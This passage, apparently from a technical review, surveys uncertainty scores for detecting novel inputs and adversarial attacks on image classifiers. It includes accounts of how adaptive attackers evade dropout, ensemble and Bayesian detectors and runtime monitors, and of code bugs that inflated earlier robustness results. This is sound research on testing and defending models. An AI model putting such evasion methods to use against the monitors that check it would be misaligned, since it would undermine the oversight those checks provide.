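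The best methods were credal, meaning that they give a set of plausible probability distributions for each input and derive their epistemic score from that set. All the credal methods in the table build their sets from ensembles. The last column is for selective prediction on normal images, where the model rejects the images with the highest total uncertainty. It gives the accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage. This average depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on the uncertainty score.

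| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.927 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 |
| MC dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
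| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 |

Seven of the 23 methods beat the single model on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The largest gains were 0.029 on near-OOD and 0.049 on far-OOD images. The ordinary ensemble improved far-OOD detection by 0.041 but near-OOD detection by only 0.006. Temperature scaling, which needs no additional networks, divides a single model's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It achieved more than half of the ensemble's far-OOD gain and did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD images.

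A detector with an AUROC around 0.8 can still accept most OOD inputs. If the scores of normal and OOD images followed two bell curves of equal width, the single model's far-OOD AUROC of 0.779 would correspond to an FPR@95 of about 71%, and the ensemble's 0.820 to about 64%.

The evidential network did worse than the single model on all three tests. PostNet, a related method that estimates the density of the training features, was barely better than chance at OOD detection. But on CIFAR-10, PostNet had AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.887, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for a single model, so results on small images with ten classes don't predict how a method will do with 1,000 classes. Hofman and colleagues see the poor results as further evidence that evidential networks don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, which fits the earlier proofs about their training losses.

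The methods also rank differently from one column of the table to another. The Laplace approximation was among the better methods for OOD detection but worse than the single model at selective prediction. A Bayesian neural network, not shown in the table, had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.930 for selective prediction but only 0.748 on near-OOD images. Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, although ensembles are consistently among the best.

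Averages hide large differences between OOD sets. The ensemble's near-OOD average of 0.783 combines 0.717 on SSB-hard with 0.849 on NINCO. Results also depend on the formula for the score. The ensemble's main results use mutual information. When Hofman and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on zero-one loss, which counts only wrong answers, the ensemble's AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 0.815 to 0.753. With MC dropout on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.898 to 0.633. The replacement measure is zero when all members choose the same class, which they usually do on both normal and OOD images, so it often gives both the same score.

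### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem, which is that the features a classifier learns to tell its own classes apart may not distinguish those classes from everything else. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. It had 95% accuracy on its own three classes, but the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats' because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. A distance score based on these features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

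To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell normal images from OOD ones using the features that an ImageNet classifier computed for them. They then tested it on images it hadn't seen. The oracle has a large advantage over a real detector, which would have no OOD examples to learn from. It still couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes in a similar style. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but it is the error of the best linear classifier they could train, and a more flexible one might make fewer errors. However, no detector restricted to these features could do better than one that uses the ratio of their densities in the two groups, and even that detector couldn't distinguish images whose features coincide.

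Li and colleagues also found that detection can suffer even when the features contain the necessary information. The Mahalanobis score measures an input's distance from the centre of each class, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. Only some directions distinguish a given OOD set from normal images, and the others add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

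Results also depend heavily on the type of novelty. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines models trained on images from a single domain and calls the problem of detecting new classes within that domain "largely unsolved". At the usual threshold, one Mahalanobis detector accepted 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images showing new classes from the same domain. A detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95%.

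### Familiar images with high uncertainty and new ones with low uncertainty

Many scores use only a classifier's outputs, such as its top probability or the entropy of its prediction. These scores measure uncertainty about which known label is correct. Li and colleagues show that this differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and that the scores therefore flag some inputs from that distribution and miss some from outside it.

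Many ImageNet photographs show more than one of the 1,000 classes. A photograph of a desk might include a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and mixed them with images from ImageNet-OOD. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, even though the multi-class images came from the training distribution. The classifier was appropriately uncertain about these images, but a detector would reject many of them as novel.

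The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about something it has never seen. On the "striped" images in Textures, the output-based scores did about as well as chance, because the models were as confident about them as about normal images. Li and colleagues then tested fourteen models on three OOD sets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% with the top probability as the score and above 60% with each of the other three scores, so on average more than half of the OOD images passed as normal.

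One test on text used BART, a language model trained on pairs of sentences from the Multi-NLI dataset. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on normal pairs. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences from image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, so the scores couldn't detect these inputs at all. On QNLI, which consists of questions and sentences from Wikipedia, the FPR@95 was 83% to 88%.

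The SNLI result is less alarming because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so BART may often have been right to be confident. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a detector for summarization models that measures distances between internal representations. It had an average AUROC of 0.964 and an FPR@95 of 16%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the SNLI result because the task and the OOD texts differ, but they show that some detectors can recognize novel text even though output-based scores did poorly.

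### Whether epistemic uncertainty should detect novelty

Epistemic scores avoid some of these errors, because a set of models can agree that a photograph is ambiguous. Li and colleagues object that these scores still measure the wrong quantity. With unlimited training data, the posterior would settle on one hypothesis, and the mutual information score would be zero for every input. Even a perfect epistemic score would therefore fail to detect inputs from other distributions, although their density ratio would be as high as before.

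One test of the argument used a linear layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A Laplace approximation gave the posterior over the layer's parameters. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection became worse, approaching the performance of a model with a single set of parameters, which has no epistemic uncertainty.

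This experiment makes such a collapse likely, since normal data can determine all the parameters of a linear layer on fixed features. With more flexible hypotheses, some disagreement can remain. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. If every hypothesis is a straight line, enough data fix the line everywhere, including at x = 100. But if the hypotheses include curves that bend only beyond 1, no amount of data from the interval can rule these out, and the predictions at x = 100 still vary. How quickly the score shrinks on unfamiliar inputs thus depends on the model family and the prior. The ImageNet results suggest that the collapse is far from complete for ordinary networks, because even with more than a million training images, ensembles still detected far-OOD images better than a single model did.

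A low epistemic score on a novel input can be right. If the true relation is a straight line and the data have determined that line, the prediction at x = 100 is correct and the regret is zero. Low scores on novel inputs are therefore evidence against using epistemic scores to measure novelty, but not against using them to measure regret. New classes are a separate problem, because if a classifier has to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, no assignment of probabilities to the two labels is correct and the regret isn't defined. A zero epistemic score would wrongly suggest that the answer was reliable.

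### Training on outliers and using larger models

Outlier exposure trains a network on normal images with their usual labels and on a large set of unfamiliar images for which the target is an equal probability for every class. The network should then learn to be uncertain about anything unfamiliar.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what score an ideal network would learn from this. Let r be the probability that an image is normal and not one of the outliers, m the top class probability it would deserve if it were normal, and K the number of classes. The network's top probability is then

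r × m + (1 − r)/K

With ten classes, an image that is certainly normal but evenly split between two classes gets a score of 0.50. An image that is equally likely to be normal or an outlier, but would have an obvious class if it were normal, gets 0.55, so the detector would reject the certainly normal image first. Outlier exposure therefore mixes uncertainty about the label with novelty, even when training is perfect. This may make little difference in practice, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several methods with different implicit scores performed similarly when trained in the same way.

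Li and colleagues found a larger drawback to outlier exposure. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting new classes in most of the OOD sets, but not at detecting the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It was also less accurate on normal images, and its accuracy was over 10% lower on images of known classes with a changed appearance, such as corrupted photographs. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

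Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The approach works if the developer can collect examples that resemble the inputs the model will receive. This is rarely possible for a self-driving car, which may meet a different surprise each time.

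Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more varied pretraining help. A network trained on many kinds of images learns features beyond those its final task requires. The largest model they tested, ViT-G/14, was pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. Depending on the score, it accepted 45% to 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 83% to 86% for a ResNet-18. But the oracle's error on ViT-G/14's features was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse.

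Some of the improvement may come from pretraining on the test images. ImageNet-OOD consists of photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some models are pretrained on, so its "novel" classes aren't new to those models. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found a sharp rise in AUROC for models pretrained on that collection, with almost no change in their accuracy on normal images. Such pretraining is useful if it happens to cover what the model will encounter in use, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how the model handles something it has never seen.

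### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's predictions during use and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many correct ones it accepts, whether or not the inputs are novel. Their example is a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both unaltered and brightened photographs.

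One example is a photograph of a cat brightened by a factor of four, the most extreme level shown. Such images are far from anything in the training data, and the network classified only 37.9% of them correctly, but it still recognized this one as a cat. If it gave "cat" a probability of 90%, the regret would be 0.11 nats, but a perfect OOD detector would reject the answer because the image is novel.

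In the other case, the network labelled an unaltered test photograph of a frog as a ship. If it gave "ship" 98% and "frog" 1%, the regret would be 4.6 nats. The photograph came from the same source as the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would accept it, and a user relying on the detector would get no warning of the confident error.

How much the two mismatches matter depends on the mix of inputs. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on unaltered photographs and 80.4% on photographs brightened by a factor of two. Suppose a system receives 10,000 of each, and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones. The detector catches 1,960 of the network's 2,590 errors, or 76%, but also rejects 8,040 correct answers. The other 630 errors are on unaltered photographs, which the detector accepts.

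Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detectors for 27 OOD sets and two network architectures. When the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the detectors missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. New classes should be the easiest case, because every answer the network gives on them is wrong. The detectors missed more errors when the OOD inputs were altered images of known classes. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by OOD detection gave a different order from ranking them by error detection. A monitor that does well on an OOD benchmark may therefore still miss errors, and the benchmark is not a reliable way to choose between monitors.

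Their standard also affects how developers should build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs, and a monitor that learns from the full training set treats those as examples of safe inputs. Removing them raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its rejections that were justified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, partly because it doesn't require an exact definition of which inputs are OOD. It is hard to say, for example, how much brighter a photograph must be before it counts as novel.

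Judging monitors by how well they detect errors still requires unfamiliar test inputs. A test that uses only normal photographs can't measure how a monitor responds to new classes, so Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection. The developer still has to choose those inputs, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of novelty. Counting errors, like selective prediction, also doesn't separate unavoidable errors from those a better model could avoid, so a developer who wants to know where a better model would help still needs to measure regret.

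## Experiments with adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the attacker typically starts from an ordinary picture and searches for the change that raises the model's loss the most without exceeding a size limit. Some experiments limit the change to each pixel. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Others limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

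Adversarial inputs test an uncertainty score harder than unfamiliar inputs do, because an attacker can search for the model's worst cases. A model that is close to the best possible predictor on average can still make rare large errors, and the attacker can look for those with a low uncertainty score.

### Why researchers expected uncertainty to help

A common explanation was that adversarial images lie in regions of the input space where ordinary images almost never occur. Gal and Smith (2018) connect this idea with Bayesian neural networks in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. Networks drawn from the posterior make different predictions away from the training data, so a change that moves an image away from that data should raise its mutual information score.

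A lack of nearby data couldn't be the whole explanation, because Gilmer and colleagues had found adversarial inputs in regions with plenty of data. Their two classes were the surfaces of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. A network trained on 50 million points still misclassified some points that lay exactly on a sphere. Gal and Smith point out that a network built so that rotating an input doesn't change its output could have learned both spheres from one point on each.

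They prove a theorem for problems with two classes and no ambiguous examples. An idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

- Its architecture is invariant to every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, and all the networks in its posterior perfectly fit the training examples and their transformed versions.
- Its mutual information exceeds a threshold everywhere except in balls around those examples, within which its predictions stay confident.

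Suppose "confident" means a probability above 90%. The threshold is then 0.33 nats, the entropy of a 90–10 prediction. Inside the ball around a training example, the model gives the same answer as at that example. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds the threshold. The entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the top probability is below 90%. An attacker therefore cannot find an input where the model confidently gives a changed answer.

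The second condition assumes most of the conclusion, because it requires the score to be high wherever the data don't determine the answer. Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved such a network exists. In some Bayesian models, uncertainty rises too slowly away from the data, or not at all. The theorem also covers only changes in the prediction, so it excludes confident errors where the true class changes within a ball but the prediction doesn't.

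Gal and Smith tested how close a real network comes to the ideal, using images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 generated from a distribution with a known density. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The mutual information score was high where the density was low, as they had hoped. When changes were limited to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attack changed an ordinary network's answer on 52% of images and the HMC network's on 14%. Random noise of the same size changed the HMC network's answer on 10%. With a limit of 0.2, the attack changed the ordinary network's answer on 97% of images and the HMC network's on 32%.

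MC dropout did less well on real handwritten digits. Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, which are regions far from the training data where its mutual information was near zero but HMC's was not. Images from these holes did not look like digits, but the model classified them confidently. Finding the holes required only the model's reported uncertainty, not its parameters. An ensemble of dropout networks removed some of the holes, but not all.

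### When the Bayes-optimal classifier is vulnerable

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the data distribution exactly, can change its answer after a tiny change to the input. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) works out when this happens for two equally common classes with known densities. In this setting, the optimal classifier picks whichever class has the higher density at the input.

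If both classes are round clouds of equal width, and their centres are far apart compared with that width, the boundary runs midway between the centres. An attacker then has to move almost any input about half the distance between the centres to cross the boundary. This holds in any number of dimensions, so high-dimensional inputs do not make adversarial examples inevitable.

The result reverses if one class is extremely narrow in some direction and the other is not. Suppose class A follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 and class B follows one with a standard deviation of 1, both centred on zero. The optimal classifier answers A between −0.03 and 0.03 and B everywhere else, and it is right 98.7% of the time. It gives A a probability of 99% at zero, but if an attacker moves that input to 0.05, it gives B a probability of 99.96%.

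No uncertainty score based on the normal data would reveal this error. The classifier has the exact distributions, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero, and naturally occurring inputs at 0.05 almost always belong to B. The input isn't unusual, since the density at 0.05 is higher than at most of B's ordinary inputs. The attacker has changed which class produces inputs at 0.05, so a predictor built for the old distribution is confidently wrong. This is a shared error, because a posterior predictor with unlimited normal data would also make it.

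The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reaches a more reassuring result for a setting where every input has a fixed correct label. A Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but it can have them among inputs the data leave uncovered, because its optimality doesn't determine its answers on inputs that never occur. The two analyses differ partly because Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a successful attack, whether or not the new answer would be right for a natural input at that point.

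They also tested whether trained networks are vulnerable only where the optimal classifier is. They fitted mixtures of bell-shaped distributions to photographs of faces and handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the mixtures. This produced 12 face datasets and three digit datasets, each with two classes, known densities, and a symmetric and an asymmetric version. To change the optimal classifier's answer about whether a face was male or female, an attacker had to move the image an average distance of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible on the faces, while changes around 3 clearly altered the picture.

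Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, were vulnerable on all 15 symmetric datasets, even though the optimal classifier was robust. For smiling versus not smiling, the average distance needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.14, compared with 0.86 for the network. Training on up to a million images didn't help, and neither did making the networks wider or deeper. Fooling a support vector machine that compares each input with stored training examples took a distance of 2.23 after training on the same data, so the networks' errors here were avoidable regret.

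### Unaware and informed attackers

Whether a detector appears to work can depend on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector's training method but has no access to its parameters or exact training data. The third knows everything about the classifier and the detector. Attacks that take the detector into account are called adaptive attacks.

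One detector used a version of dropout uncertainty proposed by Feinman and colleagues. It ran each image through the network 30 times and added up the variances of the class probabilities to get a score. If half the runs give two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other half give 10% and 90%, the score is 0.32. The detector rejected images that scored above 0.02.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the detector caught 96% of images from two simple attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal images. It caught 75% of images from a stronger attack by an attacker unaware of the detector. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of images from the stronger attack.

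Carlini and Wagner then included the score in the attacker's objective. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attempt, which they traced to an objective that was hard to optimize. They replaced it and searched for images that many dropout versions of the network assigned to the same wrong class. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, because the score is low whenever the versions agree, even on a wrong answer.

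The table compares this detector with two others on MNIST. One adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, and the other is a separate network trained to recognize adversarial images. The last column gives the average distance the informed attacker needed. Without a detector, that distance was 2.05.

| Detector | Attacks caught, unaware attacker | Success rate, informed attacker | Distance needed |
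|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |

Dropout uncertainty caught the fewest attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, but it was the hardest of the three to evade. People could begin to notice the changes to the images at a distance of 3.68. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector took about five times the distance needed without it, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

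Hiding the parameters didn't help much. The researchers trained a substitute network on other data, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on the real network. On MNIST, 90% of the images worked, and 98% did when the average distance rose to 4.23.

The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that adversarial images lie outside the data distribution. Another of Feinman and colleagues' detectors measured how densely the features of training examples surround those of an input. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time. A further detector seemed to have found a real statistical difference on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always black in normal digits and which the attack had changed slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable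 difference.

### Four Bayesian methods under attack

Dropout only roughly approximates a posterior, so a better approximation might have done better. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this with HMC, MC dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. The parameter-space form fits a distribution over the network's parameters, while the function-space form works with the functions those parameters produce. The researchers tested these methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw networks from its posterior.

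The first experiments were on classification. On MNIST, a 40-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3 reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1%. On FashionMNIST, with a limit of 0.1, the HMC network had 6.7% accuracy under attack and the ordinary one 8.0%. All four accuracies under attack are below the 10% that guessing would achieve, so averaging over the posterior didn't protect the predictions.

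For the second task, they mixed equal numbers of normal and adversarial images and rejected those with the highest total uncertainty. They recorded the accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results. If the model gets every normal image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores about 85%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the normal images first about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for the two extremes, which treats the accuracy curves as straight lines.)

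The third task was to detect new classes, again with equal numbers of normal and unfamiliar images. Here the attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the model less uncertain about them. On MNIST, where the unfamiliar images were clothing, all four methods scored 84% without an attack.

| Method | Adversarial images, one-step attack, MNIST | Adversarial images, strongest attack, MNIST | Adversarial images, strongest attack, FashionMNIST | New classes under attack, MNIST |
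|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 87% | 60% | 41% | 47% |
| MC dropout | 83% | 27% | 29% | 20% |
| Parameter-space inference | 75% | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Function-space inference | 89% | 18% | 24% | 15% |

The one-step attack was a misleading test of the methods. Function-space inference scored highest under it but lowest under the strongest attack on MNIST. Its one-step score was high partly because its network still classified 42% of the one-step images correctly.

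The strongest attack first looked for a wrong answer and then reduced the uncertainty, but attackers didn't always need the second stage. On MNIST, a 40-step attack on the dropout network's accuracy alone lowered its detection score to 25%. The network misclassified the attacked images and was less uncertain about them than about normal ones. The dropout detector had caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images, and the difference is probably due to the attacks' different aims. Their attack looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer, so it tended to stop near the boundary between classes, where the networks sampled by dropout disagree. An attack that raises the loss as far as the allowed change permits can go far past the boundary, where those networks agree again.

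HMC scored 60% on MNIST, which is above chance, so its uncertainty still gave some information about which answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues describe all methods as failing and coming close to the worst possible score, which understates this result. On FashionMNIST, however, HMC did worse than random rejection, as it did with disguised new classes on both datasets. The three methods that need less computation got almost exactly the worst possible score when they had to detect new classes on CIFAR-10 under attack.

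These results don't establish how an exact posterior would behave, because the HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters and Feng and colleagues used 100 samples from its posterior. Larger networks would require far more computation. Still, the better approximation improved detection but didn't protect the predictions. One would expect this if some of the errors come from the prior and the data, and not just from failures to compute the posterior.

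### Errors in earlier positive studies

Feng and colleagues also examined four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks and found mistakes in the code of all of them. One mistake, applying the softmax function twice, appeared in all four. Bayesian networks usually output probabilities, but standard attack software expects raw class scores and uses softmax to convert them to probabilities. The second softmax flattens the predictions (with ten classes, 100% becomes 23%), which distorts the signal the attack uses to change the image.

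Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had reported that HMC networks kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a multi-step attack. Corrections lowered that figure to 2.2%, and lowered the figure for parameter-space inference from 93.8% to 0.1%. Besides the double softmax, very large class scores had caused numerical overflow, so the gradients, which an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, were zero for many images. This stalled the attack and made the networks look robust. Feng and colleagues accept the theory in these papers, which concerns the limit of infinite data, but argue that it doesn't explain how real networks behave.

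A second study by Smith and Gal reported that epistemic uncertainty helps detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Their code let the network use statistics of each test batch, even though the normal and adversarial images were in separate batches. It also clipped the noisy comparison images so severely that they lost most of their content. After corrections, the detector was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

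The fourth paper, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks robust. Its attack targeted one randomly chosen network at a time, even though the final prediction averaged many. Correcting the attack lowered accuracy from 3.6% to 0.04% under the standard limit on changes to MNIST images.

An attack has failed if accuracy doesn't collapse as the limit on changes to the image grows, because with a large enough limit the attacker can replace the image completely. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a further test for weak attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They observe that only a handful of the hundreds of published defences have held up, because many were tested with weak attacks, which can miss adversarial examples that exist.

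### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty estimates without changing its answers. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that makes a model's correct answers look uncertain and its wrong answers look certain. Selective prediction then rejects correct answers and keeps wrong ones, although the model's overall accuracy is the same. The attack requires the true labels, which a real attacker may not have.

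Other researchers have attacked most of the main families of scores. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with first showing that Bayesian detection of adversarial examples is vulnerable. Grosse's team attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a model that infers a distribution over functions directly. Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) defeated the detection of new classes by models related to evidential networks, and Zeng and colleagues (2022) defeated detection by ensembles.

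*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents a general attack method for regression and classification. The attacker can target any average over the model's predictive distribution, such as its mean or entropy, or push the whole distribution towards a chosen one. The method needs only samples from the predictive distribution, so it works even when the exact posterior is unavailable. Arce and colleagues report that it was highly effective at changing predictive uncertainty. They mainly assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but extend the method to attackers with partial knowledge.

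The simplest test case shows why even a correct epistemic score may stay low. A Bayesian linear model learned from 700 points that the outcome is about −x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. The attacker started from the input (0, 0), where the prediction is about 0, and wanted to move the predicted mean to 3. The smallest change that does this produces an input of about (−0.6, 1.2). The model's variance formula gives an epistemic variance of only about 0.003 there. The new input is ordinary, and 3 would be the right prediction for a genuine case with those values. The prediction is wrong only because the case's true values are (0, 0), and the model has no information about them.

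### Detecting attacks in batches

A group of altered inputs may differ from normal traffic even when each one looks normal on its own. The detector *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. It tests whether a batch of recent queries comes from the same distribution as a stored set of clean examples, rather than judging each input individually.

The program compares how widely the classifier's features spread within the clean examples and within the queries, and how the features in each group vary when small random noise is added to each image. To set the alarm threshold, it pools the two groups, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two, and records how large a difference arises by chance. If chance differences exceed the threshold 5% of the time, a service that checks 1,000 clean batches a day will have about 50 false alarms a day.

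Older tests of this type compared the average features of the two groups and needed large batches. In one experiment, such a test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255, *USAD* detected almost all of them from batches of ten. It also worked when only part of the batch was adversarial, in tests where that part was as small as 20%.

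Zhou and colleagues report that the detector also withstood an adaptive attack. This is more informative than success against unaware attackers, but how much more depends on the strength of the adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's own first attempt against dropout uncertainty had failed too. The test also responds to any relevant change in the distribution, so a harmless change in users' photographs can set it off. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A developer could use an alarm to trigger human review, but an attacker who needs only one wrong answer may be able to hide that query among many normal ones.

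### Why robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting adversarial inputs and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks if computation is unlimited and the limit on perturbation size changes by a factor of two. This holds even though a detector only has to refuse an answer, which seems easier than giving the correct one.

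Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to a distance of 8 around a normal image. This means that it accepts the image and classifies it correctly, and that for any altered version within 8 it either gives the right answer or refuses. One can turn it into a classifier that always answers and is robust up to a distance of 4:

1. Run the detector on the image received. If it accepts, return its answer.
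2. If it refuses, search all images within a distance of 4 for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds when the attacker has moved the image by at most 4, because the original lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image, but that image is within 4 of the altered one and therefore within 8 of the original. The detector accepts nothing in that range with a wrong label, so the answer is right.

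The construction also works in reverse. A detector can use a classifier that is robust up to a distance of 4, refusing an input whenever the classifier labels some image within 4 of it differently. Suppose the detector accepts an altered image within 8 of the original. Then the classifier gives the same label to every image within 4 of the altered one. One of these images is halfway to the original, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is within 4 of the original, so the shared label is correct.

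A classifier that abstains when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold counts as a detector in this sense. The theorem applies to any such score, including those based on ensembles, posteriors or distances in feature space. If the score reliably caught adversarial errors up to some distance, a classifier robust up to half that distance would also exist.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors, comparing the robust accuracy that each detector's results implied with that of the best classifiers at half the distance. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 30%. Another detector was said to work on MNIST at a distance larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. At that distance,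 an attacker can turn one digit into another, and no detector could identify the change. The 12 also included Feinman and colleagues' work, the source of the dropout score. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

The theorem's construction is infeasible for a deep network, because step 2 has to search an enormous number of candidates for an accepted image. A practical robust detector could therefore exist without a practical robust classifier. Tramèr's scepticism also rests on an empirical argument that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but much less on new ones, and more computation hasn't closed this gap. The construction needs no additional training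 data, so a detector that implied a way to close the gap would be surprising.

Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a separately developed detector had 37% for changes up to twice as large (8/255). The detector was efficient, so in this case the equivalence held approximately without an infeasible search.

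The proof applies to detectors that test one input at a time and to attacks that keep the altered input within a set distance of the original. It doesn't cover tests on batches, such as *USAD*. It also doesn't cover attacks that place a conspicuous patch anywhere in an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a distance in the sense the proof requires.

Adversarial training is still the main empirical defence that has survived repeated testing, but it is difficult to combine with Bayesian methods. Feng and colleagues object that replacing the training images with attacked ones changes the data that the posterior depends on. The result may be more robust, but it no longer approximates the posterior for the original data, so disagreement among its predictions no longer represents epistemic uncertainty in the original sense. They also note that studies of such combinations have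 measured only whether the answers survive an attack, not whether the uncertainty estimates do.

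## Experiments in which a learned score is optimised

A program that generates many options and keeps the one with the highest learned score finds errors in the model, even when nobody is attacking it. The winning option usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the model overrates it.

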